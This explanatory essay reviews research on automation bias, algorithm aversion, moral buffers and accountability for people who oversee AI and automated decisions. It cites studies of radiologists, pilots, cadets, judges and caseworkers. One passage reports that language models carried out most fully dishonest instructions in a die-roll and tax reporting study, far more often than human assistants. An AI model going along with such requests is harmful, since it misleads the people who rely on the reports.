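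Expertise doesn't remove the problem. Dratsch and colleagues found in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) that wrong AI suggestions made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience, though the less experienced ones were more likely to follow them. Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced airline pilots were more likely to miss events that the automation had not flagged. Long experience with reliable equipment may teach people to expect it to work.

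Newer AI systems may affect experts differently, since they can explain a wrong answer fluently or carry out many steps before anyone reviews their work. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies and described research on modern AI workplaces as still limited.

### Recruiters and bankers who ignored good advice

Professionals can also rely on a system too little. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals'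 pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

One group decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI system that left out gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a "generic" system that used both. This system favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, and the researchers told the group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not make people more selective, as they were equally likely to follow either system. But they didn't follow either very closely. Even when one applicant had a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored the grades. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the system. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

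The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed the outcome. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. With the fair system, that preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into discrimination against women. This explains why the Commission's summaries can sound contradictory. The EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while the EU Policy Lab (2025) warned that oversight alone was not enough to prevent discrimination. A small influence in the same direction across thousands of applications can disadvantage a whole group, even if reviewers reject the advice almost half the time.

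The generic system was also more accurate, at about 91% compared with 85% for the fair one in both hiring and lending. Its advice was wrong because it was discriminatory. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, so some may have recognized the discrimination and accepted it. That would be a different failure from automation bias, and better checking would not fix it.

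### When deference is justified

If a system is usually more accurate than the person reviewing it, following it prevents errors. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with a program on 100 benefit claims. The program is right on 70 of them and the caseworker on 30. Four ways of handling these claims give very different results.

| What the caseworker does | Follows the program when it is right | Follows the program when it is wrong | Correct decisions |
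|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 30 |
| Follows it 70% of the time, at random | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 58 |
| Always follows it | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70 |
| Checks each file before deciding | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84 |

Always following the program is much better than always resisting it, and better than occasionally resisting it to show independence. Checking the file is better still, even though the caseworker then rejects seven correct recommendations. Checking helps because the caseworker then follows the program far more often when it is right (90%) than when it is wrong (30%).

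The table also helps separate bias from reasonable mistakes. A caseworker who always follows the program makes 30 errors. If 21 of those files contain a letter or payslip that contradicts the program, those 21 errors are automation bias, because the caseworker could have caught them. The other nine are reasonable mistakes if nothing in the files could have revealed them. Researchers can't distinguish the two from the rate of agreement alone. They also have to know when the advice was wrong and what the reviewer could have seen.

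In the 1999 simulator study, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the students' errors as a reason for alarm about cockpit design.

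Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm each error does. The total counts all errors equally, so a missed routine alert would count as much as a missile fired at a friendly aircraft. If a mistake on one of the 12 faulty events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on one of the others, the aid would have done more harm than good despite the higher score.

If a system is more accurate than the human reviewer on every kind of case, and the reviewer sees only what the system sees, deferring to it may be the best the reviewer can do. But the reviewer's approval then gives no extra protection to the person whose claim or life is at stake. To add protection, the reviewer needs evidence that the system lacks, such as evidence from a phone call to the claimant or a second camera, and enough time to use it.

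## How automated advice changes the sense of being responsible

A reviewer with good evidence and enough time may still approve a recommendation they doubt, because the decision no longer feels like theirs. Mary Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributed this to a moral buffer, the distance that an interface or automated adviser puts between a person and the sense of having caused harm. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) gives the example of APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers intended it only for consultation, and its forecasts are better for groups of patients than for individuals. But if overworked staff come to treat the forecast as the default, they can tell themselves that the computer decided to end life support.

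Unlike Bandura's moral disengagement, a moral buffer is part of the equipment or procedure and offers an excuse that a person may or may not use. The blank round in a firing squad is an example.

Cummings thought that even small design choices could weaken users' sense of responsibility, and criticized a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Software that acts by itself and gives little feedback can also seem to have a will of its own, as when airline pilots ask of their flight computers, "Why did it do that?"

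Cummings did not test whether moral buffers change decisions, and much of the argument relied on physical distance. Cummings cited a claim by the military writer Dave Grossman that almost nobody refuses to fire from far away. Some drone crew members have since opted out of strikes, which gives reason to doubt this. But automated advice could weaken felt responsibility without physical distance, by narrowing the choice, seeming to share the blame, or letting people ask for an outcome without specifying the wrongful act that produces it.

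### When only one option is left

The delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues tested what happens when software narrows people's choices. Participants had ten seconds to take in each emergency and up to seven more to pick an action or reject them all. The simulated decision support greyed out unsafe actions. In the first nine emergencies, it always left the correct action available.

After the unavoidable crash in the tenth, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. People who could select only one action agreed least. Ratings did not differ significantly among those who could select from two, four or six actions, but with about 70 people in each group, the study could have missed small differences.

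Cutting the options from six to two had no detectable effect on accuracy or felt responsibility. Going from two to one made people more accurate but left them feeling less responsible, so the trade-off between safety and felt responsibility appeared only at this last step. The support removed the least suitable actions first, and participants would presumably have avoided most of those anyway.

Two options probably preserved felt responsibility because they still left a real decision. Someone who picks one of two actions and sees the drone crash can think they should have picked the other. Someone offered only one action could take it or do nothing, and doing nothing could not save the drone. Participants rejected every action offered in fewer than 2% of decisions. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it separately. For example, it didn't offer two actions that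 obviously led to the same result.

Nobody could have prevented the final crash, though, so the people who felt less responsible for it were more accurate. Felt responsibility seems to depend on whether people believe they have a choice, and a designer could therefore preserve it by leaving a second, useless button on the screen. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices", which would make operators feel responsible without giving them any control.

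Many reviewers see only one recommendation, but they can refuse it. If a programmer refuses to let an agent delete a directory, the files remain. Because approving and refusing are both meaningful options, a yes-or-no prompt need not weaken felt responsibility as the single drone action did. But if managers routinely overrule refusals, the reviewer is in much the same position as the people who had only one action.

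The gain in accuracy also depended on the support being right. Suppose operators with two options choose correctly 80% of the time. Software that leaves them only one action cuts errors from 20 in 100 to 2 if it is right 98% of the time. If it is right only 70% of the time, errors rise to 30 in 100, and the operators can do almost nothing about them.

It is unclear whether people with one option shifted blame to the AI. The paper's abstract says judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change, but the results section reports a significant difference in these judgments between the groups with one and six options. The paper does not say which group held the AI more responsible. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly.

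### Sharing a strike decision with software

Adriana Salatino, Arthur Prével, Emilie Caspar and Salvatore Lo Bue studied whether people feel that software shares the blame when it gives them advice. In a pilot study reported in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. A grid showed groups of allied soldiers and, in two-thirds of the trials, one enemy. If the cadet left the enemy alone, five allies would die. An attack would kill the enemy but, in the difficult trials, might also kill 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby. The probability ranged from 10% to 50%, depending on how close they were.

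A cadet who wanted to minimize expected allied deaths should attack when

number of allies at risk × probability of killing them < 5

With 20 allies at a 20% risk, the expected loss from attacking is four allies, so attacking is better. With 30 allies at the same risk, the expected loss is six, so holding fire is better.

The cadets did one block of trials with a basic display, one with an added scale showing the risk to allies, and one with a yes-or-no recommendation. After each block they rated how responsible they felt for their decisions, from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The cadets still felt largely responsible in every block, but even the risk scale, which gave no recommendation, lowered their ratings significantly.

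The cadets attacked 54% of the time, and the support had no significant effect on this rate. But the rate does not show whether they followed the recommendations, because the 15 difficult situations were evenly balanced. Attacking minimized expected deaths in seven of them, holding fire did so in another seven, and one was a tie. A cadet who followed every recommendation would attack about half the time, as would one who chose at random.

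A better measure is how often cadets chose the action with the lower expected losses. Across all trials they did so 94.1% of the time with the basic display, 92.6% with the risk scale and 95.8% with the recommendation. Only the difference between the last two was significant. So the cadets felt much less responsible when they had a recommendation, but their decisions were at least about as good. But the recommendations were never wrong by this standard, so the pilot study could not show whether cadets would have followed bad ones.

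The same four researchers then varied the kind of advice in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025). Cadets again decided whether to attack when there was a risk of collateral damage, either without AI, with an "aggressive" AI or with a "conservative" one. The advice influenced their decisions in morally difficult situations, and they rated themselves less responsible with either AI than without one. This connects felt responsibility and conduct more closely than the pilot did. But because responsibility ratings fell with both kinds of AI, we can't infer from the drop alone whether a cadet became more or less willing to attack.

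The researchers also measured the sense of agency indirectly. In the pilot, they used time estimates like those in Caspar's experiments on orders and found that automated support had no significant effect on the sense of agency. The two drone studies also had opposite results for difficult decisions, which were associated with a weaker sense of agency in the pilot and a stronger one in the 2025 study. Ratings of responsibility fell more consistently, but people may report what they think they ought to feel.

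*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), a further study with 36 cadets and officers, found a smaller drop. Participants rated their responsibility at 69 on average with AI advice and 75 without it, again on a scale from −100 to 100. Having four seconds to decide instead of 15 lowered the ratings by about two more points. The paper reports a significant effect on attacks only from the type of situation, although the researchers had expected people in a hurry to rely more on the AI.

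Another set of experiments seems to contradict these results. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked people to imagine approving bank loans with either an AI or a human colleague, then learning that the team had made a harmful mistake. It was unclear who had caused it. In the first experiment, with 302 people, participants rated their own responsibility at 48 out of 100 with the AI and 41 with the human. In two of the later experiments, where people also rated their own responsibility, the gap was about ten points. The researchers argue that people see an AI as having little freedom to act differently, so they place more of the responsibility on the person working with it.

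Both sets of results can be true because the comparisons differ. Salatino's group compared working with an AI to deciding without its help, while Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI partner to a human one. Sharing a decision with anyone may make people feel less responsible, and an AI may have a weaker effect than a colleague. If so, software could make a loan officer feel more responsible if it replaces a human adviser, but less responsible if the officer used to work alone.

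### Asking for a result without spelling out the lie

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) measured how people behaved when they could leave the details of cheating to a machine. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so someone who reported ten sixes would gain an extra 25 cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

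| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

Someone who cheats by writing rules has to state the lie, for example by telling the program to report a six whenever the die shows a one. With the dial, they can ask for profit and leave the lying to the program. Köbis and colleagues argue that the dial makes cheating easier because it lets people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

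The figure for the dial needs some caution because the researchers counted only one of its seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, as honest. Someone who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of counting as honest, which is close to the observed rate. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the size of the reported rolls instead, so the scoring can't explain the whole pattern. The stakes were also very small and nobody was physically hurt, so we can't assume that people would be equally relaxed about a dial that traded civilian lives for military gain.

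The vagueness of the request seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a person and a language model. Roughly a quarter of the instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no detectable difference between those for the person and those for the model. A fourth study used a tax task in which the tax went to the Red Cross. Participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the person to declare 85.0%, a small but significant difference. No participant in these studies set a dial for a human assistant, so the results can't fully separate the effect of the machine from the effect of a vague instruction.

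The human assistants carried out only about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions, even though they could earn more by complying, while the language models carried out about 60% to 95%. Both followed honest instructions almost all the time, so the people were selective in what they refused, though the dishonesty in this task was obvious. Replacing a human subordinate with software can therefore remove someone who might have refused. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, so current systems may comply less often. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions.

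People may also feel less connected to the outcome when they give an instruction instead of acting themselves. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) found that people had no instinctive sense of agency over the results of commands they gave a computer. That would fit the delegation results from Köbis and colleagues, who also asked participants about guilt and responsibility but found no clear pattern. Their experiments show that the way people give instructions can change how honest they are, but not that weaker feelings of responsibility are the reason.

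*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* reports an experiment in which people deciding how much money to give someone else could involve an AI in the decision. Those who did so gave less, and people who held the AI more responsible were more likely to involve it. Generous people were more likely to involve it than selfish ones, perhaps because keeping the money would otherwise have made them feel worse. But because participants chose whether to use the AI, some may have already decided to keep more money and wanted an excuse, in which case the AI did not cause them to give less.

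### From a rating to a decision

If having a machine to blame makes people careless, it should affect their decisions as well as their answers to a questionnaire. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues looked for such an effect in 81 Australian military cadets in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*. Each cadet watched 12 clips of people approaching or passing friendly soldiers and clicked to shoot anyone who showed hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of an AI system that identifies objects, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels did not significantly change how often cadets made the right decision.

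The cadets had good reason to ignore the labels. The researchers had warned that the labels could be wrong, and the cadets, unlike Holbrook's participants, could keep watching the person. The labels also named objects rather than recommending shooting, so they offered less of an excuse than a recommendation would. The result is evidence against the idea that people automatically defer to anything an AI puts on a screen, but it is a weak test of the moral buffer.

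Most of these studies measured behaviour in some form, but few measured it alongside felt responsibility in a way that could connect the two.

| Study | Felt responsibility | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Faas and colleagues | Lower with one option | More accurate with one option |
| Salatino and colleagues, pilot | Lower with more support | No significant change in attacks |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Lower with either AI | Advice influenced difficult decisions |
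| Salatino and colleagues, time pressure | Slightly lower with AI | No effect of AI on attacks reported |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Higher with an AI than a human partner | Not measured |
| Köbis and colleagues | No clear pattern | Less honest when instructions were vague |
| *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* | People who involved the AI held it more responsible | Gave less money when they involved the AI |
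| Dobos and colleagues | Not measured | No significant effect of labels |

Feeling less responsible after a crash does not show that a person chose worse. The drone participants in Faas and colleagues' experiment rated their responsibility after their last decision, so the crash they were rating could not have affected their earlier choices. A low rating may also accurately describe how little someone contributed.

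A moral buffer would cause worse decisions only if people expected to feel less responsible and therefore checked less carefully or approved something they doubted. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same mix of right and wrong recommendations, varying only how responsible each group expected to feel, and counting how often each group accepted the wrong recommendations and refused the right ones. None of these experiments did this. A cadet who follows an aggressive AI and reports feeling less responsible may have attacked because some of the blame would fall on the AI, or because its advice seemed better informed.

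## Making a named person answerable

If automated advice lets people feel that a decision is partly the machine's, an obvious remedy is to name one person who must answer for it. A hospital might print the approving doctor's name on every discharge form, and an army might require an officer to sign for each target.

A rule that makes a named person answerable changes what people expect to happen afterwards, but it may not make them feel more responsible. Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation of having to explain and justify a decision to someone else, usually someone who can reward or punish. A clerk who dreads an audit is accountable in this sense, even if the clerk thinks the decision was really the manager's. A nurse alone on a night shift can feel responsible for a patient's fall even if nobody will ever ask about it.

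### When expecting questions improves thinking

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that people think most carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, wants accuracy, and cares more about how people reached the decision than about how it turned out.

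Without these conditions, people can satisfy an audience more easily. They can say what they know it wants to hear or, if they have already committed themselves, they tend to look for arguments that they were right. A caseworker whose manager is known to hate fraud can stay out of trouble by stopping claims, but one who must present the file to an unfamiliar panel has to prepare for objections from both sides.

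Even careful thought doesn't always help. In some experiments, accountable people gave more weight to irrelevant details, apparently because they tried to use all the information they had. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

An audience with unknown views is also hard to find outside a laboratory. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, points out that most people answer to managers or voters whose opinions they know. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with advertising agency staff in which accountability sometimes led people to emphasize information acceptable to those they answered to over more accurate information.

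Elected judges seem to respond in a similar way. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines American judges who decide whether defendants stay in jail before trial. Shortly before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon after the vote, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. Public scrutiny therefore put more people in jail without making the public noticeably safer. The judges were probably protecting themselves from the one mistake voters would hear about, releasing a defendant who then commits a crime.

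Lerner and Tetlock's preference for judging the process over the result has exceptions. In the forecasting study *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, people who answered for their process shared knowledge more effectively, but those who answered for both process and results were more accurate than those who answered for process alone. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but an officer who refuses a strike may never learn what the target would have done.

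### What the reviewer has to answer for

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a flight simulation like the one in their 1999 experiment. They told some students beforehand that they would have to justify either their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed, or how well they kept the symbol on target. The other students did not expect to justify anything. Students who had to justify their overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission, but those who had to justify their speed or tracking did not.

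So people seem to direct their effort at whatever they expect to be asked about. A manager who asks reviewers only how many cases they closed is holding them accountable only for speed. Extra effort also helped in the simulation because the gauges were reliable and students could check them at a glance.

Later results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid unless the researchers held them accountable. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tried to make airline pilots accountable in a flight simulator, with no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Perhaps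 their profession had already taught them to feel accountable, so an experimenter's instructions could add little. It might also be that conscientious pilots are more likely both to check the automation and to say they feel accountable, without one causing the other.

The experiment closest to an office reviewer's job casts more doubt on the remedy. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, mostly psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, and the researchers presented it to some participants as an AI system. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognize an academic title. Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' individual pages.

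One group received basic instructions. A second also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all the relevant information. A third read that European data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

The third group agreed more strongly than the first that a sense of responsibility had made them check the ratings (3.50 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the software's record of their clicks, page visits and time did not show the extra checking the researchers had predicted. If the researchers had relied on what people said, they would have concluded that the legal notice worked. The group that had read about errors did check more. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect of responsibility,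 and answering a student questionnaire is much less daunting than facing an inquiry.

Wilkins found nearly the reverse. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their play, and the other half believed nobody was collecting their data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify themselves. This is weak evidence because the study was small and compared the groups on eleven measures. But together the two experiments suggest that asking people whether they feel accountable is a poor way to find out whether accountability has changed their behavior.

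Few experiments have tried to repeat Skitka's result with current AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes only that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The three studies in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) offer a partial parallel. When nothing was at stake, people with AI advice answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers with wrong ones. Paying people for accuracy made them rely on the AI less and override it more often, but it did not detectably reduce the AI's effect on their willingness to admit that they didn't know. They did not have to explain their answers to anyone, so the studies tested a motive to be accurate rather than accountability.

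Making people answer for the wrong thing can reduce accuracy. Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, had 220 people classify 50 blurred pictures. After each answer they saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it. Everyone had to join a short video call at the end to hear whether they had won a bonus, which depended only on accuracy. Half also knew that the researcher on the call would review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. That group switched 4.5 percentage points less often and its accuracy was 2.7 points lower, even though the review did not affect the bonus and the researcher was a stranger. An employer who audits how often reviewers agree with a system might likewise lead them to reject good advice in order to look independent.

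### The penalties for each mistake

In many workplaces the pressure runs the other way. Overriding the system looks like a personal decision, whereas following it looks like procedure. Suppose a program advises stopping a family's benefit, and the caseworker thinks there is a probability p that this advice is wrong. If the caseworker overrides the program and it was right, the manager imposes a penalty C. If the caseworker follows it and it was wrong, the penalty is F. A caseworker who wants only to stay out of trouble will override when

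p × F > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as p > C / (C + F).

| Penalty for overriding correct advice (C) | Penalty for following wrong advice (F) | The caseworker overrides if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Never overrides |
| 10 | 1 | 91% |
| 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 20% |

Suppose a caseworker faces a penalty of 10 for wrongly overriding the program and 1 for wrongly following it. If the caseworker is 80% sure that the program is wrong to stop a family's money, overriding it has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 10 = 2, while following it has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The caseworker will therefore still stop the family's money.

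The right threshold depends on how much harm each mistake does. If stopping an honest claim is four times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, the caseworker should override whenever the chance of error is above 20%. Penalties of 4 for the first mistake and 1 for the second would produce that choice. Because only the ratio matters, an agency that doubles both penalties will frighten its caseworkers more without changing their decisions.

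Larger penalties can still make it worthwhile to check. Suppose a phone call to the family would settle the matter, but the caseworker minds making it as much as a penalty of 0.5. If the chance of error is 30% and the penalties are 10 and 1, following the program without calling has an expected penalty of 0.3, so the caseworker doesn't call. Doubling both penalties raises this to 0.6, which makes the call worthwhile. Fear can therefore improve decisions if there is something useful to check and time to check it.

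The manager must also find out about the mistakes. An audit may reveal that the agency paid a fraudulent claim, but the manager may learn of a wrongly stopped claim only if the family appeals. If one family in five appeals, the caseworker's expected penalty falls from 4 to 0.8, and the threshold for overriding rises from 20% to 56%. An agency could correct this by reopening a random sample of the claims it stops.

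Real reviewers also care about the family, so the model is an exaggeration. But bail decisions give some evidence that penalties matter. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases where judges received a recommendation with cases where they did not. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright argues that the recommendation itself had an effect, separate from that of the prediction behind it, and that this is consistent with judges facing less blame for a mistake if they followed an algorithm's recommendation. The data don't show what the judges were thinking. In a summary for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Albright says more cautiously that recommendations may change "the cost of certain decisions".

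Whether such cover is harmful depends on the case. A judge who detains low-risk people only for fear of bad press may decide better when able to point to an algorithm's recommendation. But the same cover would let a judge follow a bad recommendation without much worry.

### Blame without control

Naming someone can also be unfair to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organization behind it.

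One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic between Rio de Janeiro and Paris in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night and with unreliable readings, which their training had hardly prepared them for. One of them kept pulling the nose up until the aircraft stalled. At very low speeds the stall warning stopped because the computer treated the readings as invalid, so it could start again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Much of the public discussion nevertheless focused on pilot error.

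The pilots did make a grave mistake, and that is compatible with calling them a moral crumple zone. Elish objects that blame stopped with them, although designers and airlines had created a job in which people rarely flew by hand and then had to do so in the worst conditions. A person reviewing AI decisions can be in a similar position. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

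Philosophers also worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn could create such gaps, because their designers and users can't fully predict or control the machines' behavior, and blaming the machine makes no sense. Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons and war crimes is the best-known military version. Critics reply that a commander who releases a weapon knowing that it may behave unpredictably can be blamed for that choice, much as a supervisor can be held responsible for a subordinate's actions.

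Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whom ordinary people would blame. They gave 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany a story based on Sparrow's example. A general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but its pilot bombs soldiers who are surrendering. In one version the pilot is an experienced human, and in the other an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions". Participants rated the pilot's and the general's moral responsibility on a seven-point scale.

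In all three countries, people held the AI less responsible than the human pilot, but they did not find it absurd to blame the AI. The AI's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan. People blamed the general more for sending the AI than for sending the human. The combined responsibility of general and pilot did not differ significantly between the two versions, so people seem to have divided a similar amount of blame differently.

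This suggests that the public will look for someone to blame even if philosophers conclude that nobody deserves it, and a named reviewer is easy to find. It can't settle whether responsibility gaps exist, since people may blame someone unfairly. Senior people may benefit from how the public assigns blame. The general who sent the AI received less blame than the human pilot who dropped the bombs, so replacing the pilot with a machine lowered the highest level of blame that any human received. Kneer and Christen warn that people who use AI recklessly could exploit this by directing blame at the machine.

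### The EU's duties and Ben Green's objection

The EU's AI Act covers the reviewer's control more fully than the reviewer's accountability. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to enable the people overseeing them to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organizations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. For most remote biometric identification, the Act also requires two people to confirm a match. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but they are aimed at suppliers and organizations using the systems rather than at an employee who misses an error.

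None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring, credit and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

The requirement about automation bias has some support. In Kupfer and colleagues' study, people checked more when they were warned about errors, and the paper cites a flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias did better than those who hadn't. But most of Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even though they knew it could be wrong. Authority may be harder to guarantee than awareness, because an employer can give a reviewer the formal power to refuse and still punish every refusal that turns out to be mistaken, as in the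 first two rows of the table above.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, doubts that such duties can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rely on an ability people mostly lack, since experiments show that people are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Such policies fail to catch errors, make flawed systems look safe enough to use, and let the agency and the vendor blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its form of oversight works, then submit both to public review before the system goes into use.

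Suppose a program wrongly accuses 10% of families of fraud, and a city would never buy it to act alone. If officials approve it because a caseworker will check each case, and the caseworker catches a fifth of the errors, 8% of families will still be wrongly accused. The promise of review has then done more harm than good, because without it the city would not have bought the program.

Defenders of named reviewers can reply that a name at least gives the accused family someone to challenge. The family can ask the reviewer what they looked at, and a court can make the reviewer answer the same question under oath. The AI Act helps a little by giving people affected by many high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Without a reviewer, the agency may just blame the vendor, and the vendor may blame the data.

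But naming a reviewer is of limited use if they can say only that they approved the case. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that every important decision should include a record of what would have changed it, which someone else can test. A caseworker might write, "I stopped this claim because the March payslip is over the limit; I would have paid it if the payslip belonged to another person." The family can then show that the payslip was someone else's. Lumbroso contrasts this with felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges' departures from identical risk scores followed a racial pattern. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, so the pattern emerged only when researchers later analysed many cases together.

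Recorded reasons address part of Green's objection, but they help only families who appeal, one at a time and after the harm is done. They don't show whether the city should have bought the program. For that, someone more senior than the caseworker has to be answerable for the program's error rate, the penalties and the time allowed for each file. It is fair to ask a caseworker who has four minutes per claim why they missed a payslip on the first page, but if the evidence was on page thirty, whoever set the four-minute limit should have to explain.

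## Pauses, prompts and forced first judgments

A caseworker who gets an hour for each claim may still spend it on something else. Designers of review procedures therefore use friction to make people look at the evidence, or to stop an action even when nobody has looked.

Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to delete a folder. The software could keep the approve button inactive for ten seconds, which gives the programmer time to notice that the folder holds customer records. It could ask "Are you sure?", which catches a slip of the hand but gives no new information to someone who has misread the folder's name. It could ask for a typed reason. The programmer may have to open the folder to write a convincing one, which makes them more likely to notice the records, and they may be less willing to approve a doubtful deletion if they have to justify it in writing. The software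 could also ask the programmer which files to delete before showing the agent's list, so that the list doesn't anchor their judgment. All of these depend on the programmer to spot the problem, whereas a block on every deletion until the programmer obtains an exception protects the folder even if they notice nothing.

Whether a delay helps depends on why the person is careless. In *Exploring a Behavioral Model of “Positive Friction” in Human-AI Interaction*, Chen and Schmidt (2024) distinguish friction that restrains impulses, such as a waiting period before a purchase, from friction that interrupts autopilot. Someone approving a fiftieth routine request is usually on autopilot, so a ten-second wait may only give them time to get distracted. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites evidence that well-framed delays can help people tell correct advice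 from incorrect advice. It also describes research on chatbots in which users skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. La Rosa and Beretta warn in *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* that a delay can itself do harm when time is short.

A typed reason may be more useful later than when it is typed, provided that someone else can test it, as Lumbroso recommends. For example, if a programmer writes "The folder contains only temporary files from last week", a colleague can check whether that is true.

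### Thinking before accepting advice

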